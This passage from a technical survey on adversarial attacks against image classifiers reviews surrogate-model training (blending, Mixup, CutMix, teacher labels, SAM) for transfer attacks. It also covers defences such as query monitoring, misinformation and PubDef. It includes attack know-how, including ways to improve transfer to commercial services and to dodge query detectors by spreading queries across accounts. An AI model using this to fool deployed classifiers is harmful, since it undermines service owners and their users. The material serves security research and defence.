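2. The attacker blends pairs of photographs with weights from 0.3 to 0.7, in steps of 0.04.
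3. For each pair, the attacker finds the blend on which the surrogate is least confident, meaning that its highest class probability is lowest.
4. The attacker sends the target the blends from the pairs with the lowest such confidence.
5. A new surrogate trains on all the images labelled so far, and the selection can start again.

If the surrogate's highest class probability is 0.81, 0.55 and 0.70 for three blends of one pair, only the second blend is a candidate. With 1,000 photographs, the attacker has nearly 500,000 pairs to choose from. As with the generator of Sun, Cheng and colleagues, the selected images are close to the surrogate's boundary, and the attacker uses the target's outputs to correct that boundary.

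The limit of one blend per pair was essential. Without it, the selection picked near-duplicates, such as the same two pictures blended at weights of 0.50 and 0.54, and the surrogates were generally less accurate than those trained on randomly chosen blends.

The number of queries that selection saves is less clear. The target was a CIFAR-10 network with 93.31% accuracy, and the attacker had 500 photographs. With 80,000 queries, selecting blends over several rounds produced a surrogate with 86.76% accuracy, compared with 85.18% for random blends. Wang, Li and colleagues also report that 80,000 selected blends did about as well as 160,000 random ones, which would halve the number of queries.

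Both comparisons have problems. The 85.18% for random blends also appears in the paper's table as the result for 80,000 blends selected in a single round, so one of the two may be a mistake. The paper's description of the comparison requires 160,000 random blends to come from different pairs, but 500 photographs make only 124,750 pairs.

The evidence that blends can replace real photographs is stronger. With 2,000 photographs and no blends, the surrogate reached 68.09%. Adding 40,000 selected blends raised this to 86.06%, close to the 86.89% it reached with 16,000 photographs and no blends. Over part of the range, an attacker with half as many photographs could compensate by using twice as many blends.

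Wang, Li and colleagues also tested photographs from outside the target's classes, which is closer to a real attacker's situation. They took 2,000 pictures from CIFAR-100 and excluded any that showed a CIFAR-10 class. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the 2,000 photographs | 10,000 blends | 20,000 blends | 40,000 blends | 80,000 blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.27% | 84.19% | 86.06% | 87.89% |
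| CIFAR-100, other classes | 64.10% | 71.39% | 77.89% | 83.03% |

The disadvantage of using unrelated photographs shrinks from 17 points with 10,000 blends to 5 points with 80,000. The researchers describe the two attackers' results with 80,000 blends as about the same, but the attacker with unrelated photographs needed 80,000 queries to slightly exceed what the other achieved with 10,000. This agrees with *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, which found that prior knowledge of the target's data matters most in copying a model, and that an attacker without it needs more queries to compensate.

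The Active Mixup experiments measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether the method improves transfer. They also used soft labels, which gave slightly better surrogates than hard labels.

### Boundary images in distillation

Training on boundary images predates both blending methods. In *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) used boundary images to train small networks to imitate larger ones. They had full access to the larger network, so they could follow its gradient to the boundary and needed no search.

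For an image in class b and another class k, let D(x) be the larger network's score for b minus its score for k. This is positive inside class b and zero where the two scores tie. Each step moves the image by

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η · (D(xₜ) + e) · ∇D(xₜ) / ‖∇D(xₜ)‖

Here η sets the step size. The steps shrink as D falls, which stops the image from overshooting the boundary, and the small constant e ensures that it crosses. The search ends once D becomes negative. It discards the image if a third class scores higher than both, or if the image has not crossed within ten steps. Robust-model blending also follows a gradient towards another class, but takes it from K because the target's gradient is unavailable.

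The gains were again small, but Heo and colleagues averaged ten training runs and included controls that the blending experiments lack. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-8 trained to imitate a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10.

| Extra training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.66% |
| Random noise added | 86.73% |
| Altered with FGSM | 87.06% |
| Moved just across the boundary | 87.32% |

Adding noisy images gave almost no improvement, so extra images alone do not explain the gain. Ordinary FGSM images still produced more than half of it, and stopping close to the boundary added only 0.26 points. The advantage over ordinary training grew when Heo and colleagues cut the training set from all of CIFAR-10 to 20% of it, which suggests that boundary images are most useful to someone with little data.

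Heo and colleagues also compared the larger and smaller networks' decision boundaries, which is more relevant to transfer than accuracy. They did this by comparing the changes that take each test image across the two boundaries. Standard distillation mainly made these changes more similar in length, and adding boundary images made them more similar in direction as well. An attack needs a direction that works on both models, so this is the best support here for the claim that boundary images improve transfer. However, Heo and colleagues did not test transfer attacks, and an attacker without the target's weights would get less precise boundary images.

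### Boundary images without blending

Nobody appears to have replicated the blending experiments of Jalwana and colleagues. Two methods from 2024 generate their boundary images from noise. Their tests did measure transfer, but the results suggest different answers about how much closeness to the boundary matters.

In *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024) start with thousands of random images and query the target for its class probabilities (soft labels). They select the images on which the target is least confident, add random noise to make a new generation, and repeat. For CIFAR-10, 30 generations of 20,000 images take 600,000 queries, and every queried image goes into the surrogate's training set. Averaged over their tests, attacks from the resulting surrogates succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the next-best method. The method needs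 soft labels, so it would not work on a target that returns only the predicted class.

In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) train a generator instead, using hard labels from the target. One loss rewards images that the surrogate scores similarly for every class, so they lie near its boundary. Another rewards variety among images of the same class. When the surrogate and target agree on an image, the researchers also reuse its label for flipped or rotated copies, assuming that the label stays the same. This assumption is less safe near the boundary, where a small change can alter the label.

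They tested each part separately on CIFAR-10, with 30,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 32/255.

| Parts used | Surrogate's accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 23.1% | 67.9% |
| Variety | 40.8% | 70.3% |
| Closeness and variety | 38.8% | 70.5% |
| Variety and reused answers | 41.9% | 71.6% |
| All three | 43.8% | 72.9% |

Closeness alone gave the worst surrogate, and adding it to variety lowered accuracy by 2 points. It helped only when the method also reused answers, raising accuracy by 1.9 points and attack success by 1.3 points. According to Pei and colleagues, the closeness loss by itself drives images towards the points where all the classes meet and leaves the long borders between pairs of classes uncovered. Attack success rates varied little, partly because the budget was so large that even attacks made with a 23.1% accurate surrogate fooled the target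 on two thirds of the images.

The method of Biton Dor and Mirsky also moves towards points where several classes meet, because the target's highest probability is lowest there. It may avoid the same failure because its training set includes the widely spread early generations and because it makes 20 times as many queries. Blending pairs of real photographs provides some variety, since each pair's blends cross the boundary in a different place. An attacker with a fixed number of queries would therefore probably do better to search between many different pairs than to locate each crossing very precisely.

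## Mixing images when training the surrogate

An attacker who cannot query the target can still train the surrogate on mixed images, because the standard methods compute each mixture's label from the labels of the two originals. Published results on whether mixing helps transfer attacks seem to conflict, mostly because the studies labelled the mixtures differently. Zhang and colleagues found that mixing makes surrogates much worse for transfer attacks. Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, got much better surrogates by having another network label the mixtures. When they used the computed labels instead, their surrogates got worse too.

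### How Mixup and CutMix work

Both methods combine two labelled training images, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). Each label y is a list of class probabilities, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Mixup averages the images pixel by pixel, and the labels with the same weights:

x̃ = b · x₁ + (1 − b) · x₂

ỹ = b · y₁ + (1 − b) · y₂

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the other:

x̃ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

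ỹ = b · y₁ + (1 − b) · y₂

M is a grid of ones with zeros inside the rectangle, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. For CutMix, b is the share of the area from x₁. Both research teams drew b at random between 0 and 1. If b = 0.7, a cat image mixed with a dog image gets the label 70% cat and 30% dog, even if the pasted rectangle shows only grass.

The cross-entropy loss of a mixture is the same weighted average of two ordinary losses:

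L(x̃, ỹ) = b · L(x̃, y₁) + (1 − b) · L(x̃, y₂)

For the cat and dog, a surrogate that gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.76, while one that gives 0.7 and 0.3 has the lowest possible loss, 0.61. Training therefore pushes the surrogate's probabilities towards the mixing proportions, whatever the picture looks like.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 from random weights, and fine-tuned ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s on ImageNette. They varied the probability of mixing a training image from 10% to 90% and trained each version with three random seeds. For each dataset, they attacked four targets that had other architectures and were trained without mixing. The table gives the success rates of untargeted PGD attacks at 8/255 against two of the targets.

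| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | ImageNette, VGG-16 | ImageNette, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 71.4% | 93.0% | 28.7% | 42.7% |
| Mixup, 10% of images | 49.1% | 74.0% | 20.7% | 22.7% |
| Mixup, 90% | 27.6% | 40.7% | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| CutMix, 10% | 37.6% | 62.8% | 16.5% | 18.1% |
| CutMix, 90% | 15.7% | 22.6% | 8.9% | 9.3% |

Mixing only one image in ten lowered the attack's success rate against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 by 22 points with Mixup and 34 with CutMix. The error bars for that target are at most 3.5 points, so chance variation in training does not explain the drop. Success rates also fell against the other targets and at budgets of 4/255 and 16/255. The success rate of targeted attacks fell by an even larger proportion. Against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it dropped from 32.7% to 5.0% with the stronger Mixup setting and to 2.3% with the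 stronger CutMix setting.

Mixing made the surrogates slightly more accurate on clean images, which is why owners use it. On ImageNette, the surrogate trained with the heaviest CutMix setting had the highest test accuracy of the five versions in the table (97.7%), but its attacks transferred worst. An attacker who chose among the five by validation accuracy would therefore pick that one.

The same problem may affect downloaded surrogates. The usual public version of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 was fine-tuned with Mixup and random image transformations. PGD images crafted on it at 16/255 fooled an ImageNet DenseNet-121 only 37.6% of the time. Images crafted on a version trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and without those augmentations fooled it 69.9% of the time, although that version's accuracy was 4 points lower. The two versions also differ in pretraining, so Mixup may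 explain only part of the gap. Still, a tester should check how a downloaded surrogate was trained.

### What mixing does to the gradients

Mixing greatly reduced gradient similarity, as Hypothesis 1 of Zhang and colleagues predicts for any large change in the training distribution. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity with VGG-16's gradients was 0.141 for an ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate, 0.035 for one trained with Mixup and 0.036 with CutMix. Mixing also made most of the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, but smoothness did not fall steadily as the share of mixed images rose. On ImageNette, the effect on smoothness was erratic.

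Two other training methods help to separate the effect of the labels from that of the images. Cutout blanks out a random region of the picture and keeps the label. Label smoothing leaves the picture unchanged and, in its mildest setting here, gives the correct class a probability of 90% and divides the other 10% equally among the remaining classes. Against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, mild cutout left the success rate at 71.9%, while mild label smoothing cut it to 44.8%, lower than with mild Mixup. Label smoothing reduced the success rate even though it made the surrogates smoother. The label-smoothed surrogates had an average cosine with VGG-16 of 0.047, compared with 0.103 for those trained with cutout.

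Changing the labels alone can therefore reduce attack success as much as mixing does. Changing the images can also reduce it. Success fell to 53.1% with the strongest cutout setting, which could blank out most of a picture.

### When the target was itself trained on mixed images

The target's owner may well have used Mixup or CutMix to improve its accuracy, so an attacker might expect to do better by training the surrogate the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 surrogates and VGG-16 targets on CIFAR-10. The table gives untargeted success rates.

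| Target's training | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained like the target |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Mixup | 69.3% | 54.4% |
| Label smoothing | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Cutout | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| Adversarial training, very small budget | 51.3% | 77.0% |
| Adversarial training, five times that budget | 22.5% | 69.6% |

Copying the target's training method clearly helped the attack only when the target was adversarially trained. An ordinary surrogate worked better than a matching one by 15 points against a target trained with Mixup and by 25 points against one trained with CutMix.

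Gradient similarity does not easily explain the Mixup result. The gradients of two networks trained with Mixup had an average cosine similarity of 0.160, about four times the 0.038 between an ordinary surrogate and the Mixup target, yet attacks from the Mixup surrogate succeeded less often. This may be because Mixup surrogates are less smooth, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of smoothness.

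### Letting a teacher network label the mixtures

Yang and colleagues call their surrogate a "dark surrogate model", after "dark knowledge", the information in the probabilities that a network assigns to the wrong classes. The method needs a teacher, an ordinary classifier for the same task that the attacker trains or downloads. The teacher isn't the target, so the method requires no queries to the target.

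1. The attacker mixes each training image with another, using CutMix by default, and discards the computed label.
2. The teacher classifies the mixture, and its full list of probabilities becomes the new label.
3. A new network, starting from random weights, trains to match those probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, attacks transferred much better only when the surrogate was trained with both the teacher's labels and mixed images. FGSM images crafted on an ordinary ResNet-18 at 16/255 fooled a DenseNet-121 73.0% of the time. The rate was 74.1% when the ResNet-18 was trained on unmixed images with the teacher's labels, and 90.7% when it was trained on CutMix images with the teacher's labels. For attacks from a DenseNet-121 to a ResNet-18, the three rates were 45.2%, 46.2% and 72.2%.

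The ImageNet experiments also included surrogates trained on mixtures with computed labels, so surrogates could be compared with only the source of the labels changed. The table averages the published success rates over nine targets, six of which had defences. Every surrogate was a ResNet-18, and the perturbation budget was 16/255.

| Surrogate's training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.4% |
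| Mixup, computed labels | 53.5% |
| CutMix, computed labels | 52.0% |
| CutMix, teacher's labels | 78.3% |

Changing the labels on CutMix images raised success by 26 points. Mixing with computed labels made transfer worse for these surrogates, as Zhang and colleagues also found. In a test without mixing, Yang and colleagues blended the teacher's probabilities with the original one-class label. Success rose as the teacher's share increased and was highest when they dropped the original label.

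Mixing helps here because a teacher's predictions on its own training images are almost certain, so its labels for them hardly differ from the originals. When Yang and colleagues applied CutMix to the CIFAR-10 training images, the teacher's confidence dropped noticeably on roughly 40% of them. CutMix's own labels are far less confident. They give the more prominent class a probability spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so they train the surrogate to make uncertain predictions on many mixtures that a real classifier would classify confidently.

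The choice of teacher matters a great deal. A DenseNet-121 surrogate averaged 60.0% with ordinary training, 79.6% with another DenseNet-121 as its teacher and 90.2% with a ResNet-18 teacher. DenseNet-121 was the worst of the three teachers for every surrogate, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to predict which teacher will work best. A mildly adversarially trained ResNet-18 also made a good teacher. Its student beat it by 7 to 18 points on targeted attacks and took about as much computation to train as one ordinary training run.

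The gains may be smaller in practice, because the perturbation budget of 16/255 is large and the ImageNet surrogates and teachers were trained on the same photographs as the targets.

### Where the labels put the boundary

An example with two images, A and B, shows why the source of the labels could matter so much. Suppose that the target's label for a blend changes from A to B when the blend is 30% B. Mixup labels a blend that is 40% B as 60% A and 40% B. A surrogate that learns such labels exactly favours A until the blend is 50% B, so it disagrees with the target on blends between 30% and 50% B. A surrogate trained on the target's own labels, with enough blends near the change, puts its boundary at 30%.

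The error matters when the attacker starts from B. An altered image that stops at 45% fools the surrogate trained on averaged labels, but the target still classifies it as B.

With a single line, the surrogate's only error is in the distance to the boundary, but with several lines the direction can be wrong too. Suppose a second pair of images lies on a parallel line, one line-length away, and the target's label changes 70% of the way along it. The target's boundary then slants between the two lines, while averaged labels put the surrogate's boundary at 50% on both, so it runs straight across. The angle between the two models' gradients is about 22 degrees, a cosine of 0.93. If the target's boundary slants equally in 100 independent directions, the cosine falls to 1/√(1 + 100 × 0.4²), or about 0.24.

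A teacher trained on data similar to the target's might change its label at 35%, which is much closer to 30% than 50% is. Averaged labels also leave out any third class, such as the "baseball field" that Wang, Li and colleagues found between a hockey arena and a golf course.

One hypothesis that reconciles these findings is that mixed images improve a surrogate when their labels come from a network whose boundaries resemble the target's, but harm it when the labels come from averaging. This fits the opposite effects of the two kinds of label in the ImageNet test and the harm caused by label smoothing. It also fits the small gains that Jalwana and colleagues reported for target-labelled blends, although those gains have other possible explanations.

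The results for targets trained with Mixup show that the source of the labels can't be the whole explanation. Those targets also learned from averaged labels, so a Mixup surrogate should have had similar boundaries and transferred well. Its gradient similarity rose, but its success rate was still lower than an ordinary surrogate's. The teacher's labels may help mainly by making the surrogate smoother, which Yang and colleagues did not measure.

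A direct test would train surrogates of one architecture on exactly the same mixtures and change only the labels:

- averaged labels, as in Mixup
- the name of whichever original has the larger share
- the probabilities from a teacher trained on the attacker's own photographs
- the target's answers, as hard labels and as soft labels

Labelling each mixed image with the class that has the larger share keeps the boundary at 50% but removes the uncertainty from the labels. If attacks from a surrogate trained this way transfer as badly as those from one trained on averaged labels, the position of the boundary is probably the cause, but if they transfer well, the uncertainty probably is. The tester should repeat each condition with several seeds and with unmixed images, and measure gradient similarity and smoothness as well as attack success.

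The attacker's photographs should come from a different source than the target's. A teacher trained on other data may also have its boundary in the wrong place, for example at 45% instead of 35%. So if the hypothesis is right, the teacher's advantage over averaging will shrink as the attacker's data differ more from the target's, while the benefit of using the target's own answers should shrink less.

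### Mixing during the attack

Several attacks mix other pictures into the image under attack before computing the gradient. Some of their papers use the word "mixup", but these attacks don't change the surrogate's weights, so their success is not evidence that training a surrogate with Mixup helps.

The best known is Admix. As Wang and Yin (2023) explain in *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability*, it adds a faint copy of a picture from another class and averages the gradient over several such pictures:

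g = average over i of ∇ₓL(θ, x + 0.2 · xᵢ, y)

A pixel with value 100 in the original image and 150 in the added image becomes 130. The label y is still that of the original image, not an average. Admix also averages over darker copies of each mixture.

The strength of 0.2 is a compromise, because a stronger mixture makes the gradient less accurate for the original image. Wang and Yin avoid this by splitting the Mixup loss into its two terms and using only the term for the image under attack. Their method, MIST, can then mix with weights from 0.2 to 0.8. On eight ImageNet networks with a budget of 16/255, it had an average success rate of 87.9%, compared with 69.7% for Admix. MIST used 30 mixtures per step and Admix used 15, but splitting the loss also helped when both methods used the same number of mixtures and Admix had no darker copies.

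Wang and Yin suggest that mixing moves an image towards a point where several wrong classes meet, so even a model with slightly different boundaries misclassifies it. They illustrate this with two linear models in two dimensions, which is weak evidence for deep networks. Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, offer another explanation, that averaging over altered copies smooths the surrogate's gradient. They tested 46 ways of altering the image during an attack, including CutMix. Their best combination succeeded 91.8% of the time on average against adversarially trained ImageNet models, compared with at most 82.5% for earlier attacks. Simple colour changes, such as conversion to grey, did about as well as the leading methods.

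Later variants change what is mixed. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) mixes features inside the surrogate instead of pixels, and *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) pastes patches from one image into another when attacking models that take both pictures and text. Admix is now a weak baseline. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, its success rate against a VGG-16 was 20.1%, compared with 9.0% for plain I-FGSM and 93.3% for SIA, which transforms different blocks of the image separately.

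### Training methods that do help

Zhang and colleagues also trained better surrogates without mixing. They tried SAM, mild adversarial training, a penalty on the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input (the input-gradient penalty), and a Jacobian penalty, which penalizes the gradients of the network's raw class scores instead. At each training step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

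The table gives untargeted success rates at 8/255. Baidu and Alibaba are commercial image-recognition services, which the researchers attacked with the ImageNette surrogates.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | ImageNette, VGG-16 | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 28.7% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| Mild adversarial training | 82.7% | 52.1% | 38.2% | 35.0% |
| SAM | 94.1% | 58.7% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
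| Input-gradient penalty | 93.2% | 62.5% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| Jacobian penalty | 91.3% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 95.5% | 72.5% | 54.2% | 55.8% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 96.6% | 76.6% | 45.8% | 48.0% |

Combining SAM with a penalty works well because SAM makes the surrogate's gradients more similar to the target's, while the penalty makes the surrogate smoother. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients and VGG-16's rose from 0.141 to 0.196 with SAM, and to 0.219 with SAM and the Jacobian penalty. Plain PGD on the surrogate trained with both had a success rate of 96.6%, compared with 75.6% for PGD with momentum on an ordinary surrogate.

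The benefit of SAM can shrink if the attacker continues training without it. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a SAM surrogate by ordinary training at a high learning rate and attacked the resulting series of models together, the attack's success rate against VGG-16 fell from 94.3% to 87.6%.

The evidence on adversarially trained surrogates varies with the target and the strength of the training. In *Defense That Attacks*, which used ImageNet models and a perturbation budget of 16/255, switching from ordinary to adversarially trained surrogates reduced the average accuracy of ordinary targets from 32.9% to 26.6%, and that of adversarially trained targets from 48.1% to 13.2%. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no link between the robustness of defended CIFAR-10 surrogates and how well attacks crafted on them transferred, with correlations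 between −0.5 and 0.5. But it tested only ten models, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from chance. All ten were defended, so the test did not measure how a little robustness would affect an ordinary surrogate.

Almost none of this evidence involves mismatched data. The closest are the tests on commercial services, whose training data are unknown. On these services, the methods that helped on research models helped again, and the Mixup and CutMix surrogates again did worse than ordinary ones, with success rates of about 20% on Baidu and 12% on Alibaba. The results for Amazon's service are hard to interpret. With the ordinary surrogate, targeted attacks reportedly succeeded 23.0% of the time and untargeted attacks only 9.4%, so the two counts must have used different definitions of success.

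Nobody appears to have trained image surrogates with SAM or a gradient penalty on independently collected photographs and then attacked a target whose training data are known. Malik and colleagues improved an autoencoder with mild adversarial training on 20 images or fewer, but the images came from ImageNet, like the targets' training data. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) trains a SAM surrogate on data other than the victim's, but it concerns hidden triggers in models that process computer code.

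Until someone does, the penalties look like the safer choice. They work mainly by making the surrogate smoother, which the attacker can measure without the target. SAM's gain in gradient similarity was measured between networks trained on the same images, and it may shrink when the images differ. The input-gradient penalty did beat SAM on both services, but it had also beaten SAM on ImageNette, where surrogates and targets shared their data.

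## Defending a classifier whose training data are private

Keeping the training data and architecture secret weakens transfer attacks but does not make a classifier safe. The owner can also make the classifier harder to copy through queries, or train it to resist altered images. Almost all tests of these defences used attackers who trained their surrogates on the same standard datasets as the target, so the results provide little evidence of how well the defences work against an attacker with independently collected photographs.

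### How much secrecy helps

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, the upper limit on the attacker's success was 96.37% with the most closely matched surrogates and 64.48% without them. By this measure, keeping the training data private stopped about a third of the fakes that would otherwise have got through. It helped much more against AutoAttack, where the limit fell from 91.90% to 29.71%, than against CW-EOT, where it fell from 90.01% to 62.59%.

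The comparison is rough because the restricted attacker had only 30 or 40 surrogates instead of 59, and so fewer attempts at each image. But the permitted surrogates could still share the target's pretraining, and they had all learned from the same real photographs, so complete secrecy might help more. The paper concludes that hiding the details of the model and its training data does not establish robustness, which is fair at least for undefended detectors and an attacker who can find out which version of an image works.

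Hiding the choice of defence may not help much either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers, which are designed to remove any perturbation from an image before classification. With a budget of 4/255, ordinary PGD images fooled the protected classifier 16% of the time on average, compared with 79% for images crafted with a ninth, public purifier in place. The attacker had the weights of the classifier behind the purifier, so the test shows only that keeping the purifier secret gives little protection.

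### Watching for suspicious queries

An attacker who uses the target's answers as labels has to send thousands of images, and the owner may notice. The simplest precaution is to limit queries. At 1,000 a day, the 60,000 queries that Orekondy and colleagues used would take two months, but the 2,000 that Papernot and colleagues used in their reduced-query method would take two days.

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that checks for unnatural spacing between a customer's queries. For each new image, the detector finds the distance to the nearest earlier image that received the same label. An honest customer's distances should roughly follow a bell curve, and the detector raises an alarm when a statistical test finds that they don't. With the method of Papernot and colleagues, many distances instead cluster near one value, because a step of 0.1 puts each new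 MNIST image up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the image it came from.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2020) detect attacks by looking for near-copies among a customer's queries. The service stores each customer's recent queries in a compact form and flags the account if a new image is too similar to several stored ones. This method is suited to detecting attacks that repeatedly adjust one image.

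Both detectors can wrongly flag honest customers. Someone who sends video frames or several crops of one photograph also sends near-copies, and the distances between images in an unusual collection may look suspicious. A service that wrongly flags 0.1% of its 100,000 honest customers flags 100 people, perhaps to catch a handful of attackers. Storing queries also creates a privacy risk. Attackers can respond by spreading their queries over several accounts or mixing them with ordinary pictures. Neither detector can stop an attacker who builds the surrogate without queries and sends only the finished image.

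How visible the queries are should depend on how the attacker makes them:

- Scraped photographs sent once each look much like honest traffic, especially to a general image-labelling service.
- The halving search with robust-model blends sends about six versions of one photograph, all within 15/255 of the original, which a detector of near-copies could easily catch.
- Linear blends fall somewhere in between. In the largest Active Mixup test, 80,000 blends came from 500 photographs, so each photograph appeared in an average of 320 blends, but never with a weight above 0.7.

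These are predictions. Nobody appears to have tested either detector on the blends of Jalwana and colleagues.

### Misleading answers for unfamiliar images

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, answer every query but give wrong answers to images unlike the training data. The defence relies on the attacker lacking such data. It mixes the target's probabilities T(x) with those of a second network M(x), which the owner has trained to give wrong answers:

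answer = (1 − α) · T(x) + α · M(x), where α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(c − τ)))

Here c is the target's highest class probability, τ is a threshold, and ν controls how sharply the answer changes at the threshold. With τ = 0.7 and ν = 20, the answer is 98% honest for an image with c = 0.9 and 98% misleading for one with c = 0.5. Networks are often confident about unfamiliar images, so the owner also trains the target to be less confident about unrelated images.

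This defence also gives deliberately wrong answers to honest users who send blurred or unusual pictures. An undefended classifier would have given them an uncertain answer instead, so the defence could be dangerous in medicine. Average accuracy may still fall only slightly, because the target would have got many of these pictures wrong anyway.

Near-boundary blends should trigger the defence more reliably than scraped photographs. When two classes tie for the highest probability, neither can exceed 50%, so any threshold well above that catches the blend. A clear scraped photograph of a class the target was trained on may get a confident, unaltered answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested surrogates trained on public photograph collections, but they measured the copies' accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested blends or measured the defence's effect on transfer.

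The defence could also make the service easier to fool. It gives a misleading answer when the target's confidence falls below τ, so an attacker who wants a wrong label no longer has to push an image across the boundary between two classes. An owner should therefore measure attack success on the answers customers receive with the defence switched on.

### Training against attacks from public models

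Many attackers will simply download a surrogate. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, train the target to resist exactly this attacker, who can use any public model for the same task but can't train one or run an attack that needs many queries. Their training minimises

average of [ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ, y) ]

where xᵢ is the image x altered by a PGD attack on public model i, and πᵢ is the weight given to that model. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, the altered images don't depend on the target's own weights. The owner can make them once, in advance, which roughly halves the computing time of a 50-epoch run (50 passes through the training data).

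The choice of public models matters more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues use one model from each of up to four groups: ordinary models, models trained to resist small changes to every pixel, models trained to resist changes of limited overall size, and models trained to cope with natural corruption such as blur. Leaving out either of the last two groups lowered accuracy under attack by around 30 points. Using all 24 available models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about 1 point and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1 point.

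They tested the resulting classifier against all 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attacks. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under the most successful combination. The adversarially trained models in the table are the best public ones with the same architecture.

| Target's training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
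|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef did better than adversarial training on every measure, and its clean accuracy was only 0.2 to 5.3 points below that of ordinary training. Most of its protection extended to attacks not used in training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% under the attacks used in training and 88.6% under the worst of the others. On ImageNet, the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%.

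The accuracies under attack are for an attacker who uses one combination for all images. An attacker who could try several versions of each image would do better. PubDef also gives no protection if the weights leak, since a white-box PGD attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

The test of PubDef excludes an attacker who collects photographs and trains a private surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker might get past the defence. PubDef's good results against public models it was not trained against are encouraging, but most of those models were trained on the same standard datasets as the target. The obvious next test is to attack a PubDef model using surrogates trained on scraped images or images labelled by the target.

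### Resisting both transfer and query attacks

PubDef needs separate protection against attackers who adjust an image using the target's outputs. Sitawarin and colleagues tried the Square attack, which makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help the attack. They combined each model with an existing defence that adds random noise to every incoming image, which makes it hard for the attacker to tell which changes help. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

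| Target's training | Noise | Clean | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary | weak | 92.0% | 71.0% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial training | none | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial training | weak | 85.2% | 80.7% | 76.5% |
| PubDef | none | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | weak | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |

With weak noise, PubDef nearly matched adversarial training after 1,000 queries and was 7 points more accurate on clean images. The noise would do much less to stop an attacker from training a surrogate. It lowered the ordinary target's accuracy only from 96.3% to 92.0%. If both figures come from the same images, the target labeled at least 88% of them correctly both with and without noise.

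Settings that protect against transfer attacks can make query attacks easier. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They attacked a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with images crafted on ten surrogates, and separately with the Square attack limited to 500 queries, both with perturbations of up to 8/255. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 48%, but lowered accuracy under the query attack from 26% to 13%. Accuracy on unmodified images also fell, from 95% to 83%.

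Training with a low learning rate may protect a target against transfer attacks but make it easier to attack by searching directly for its decision boundary. One proposed explanation is smoothness. A low learning rate makes the target less smooth, so its gradients differ more from a typical surrogate's, but a less smooth target also tends to have a boundary closer to each image.

The results are less favorable on ImageNet, where lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 gained 9 points under the transfer attack but lost 22 points both under the query attack and on clean images. The CIFAR-10 surrogates also used the default settings, so the test does not cover an attacker who guesses that the owner used a low learning rate.

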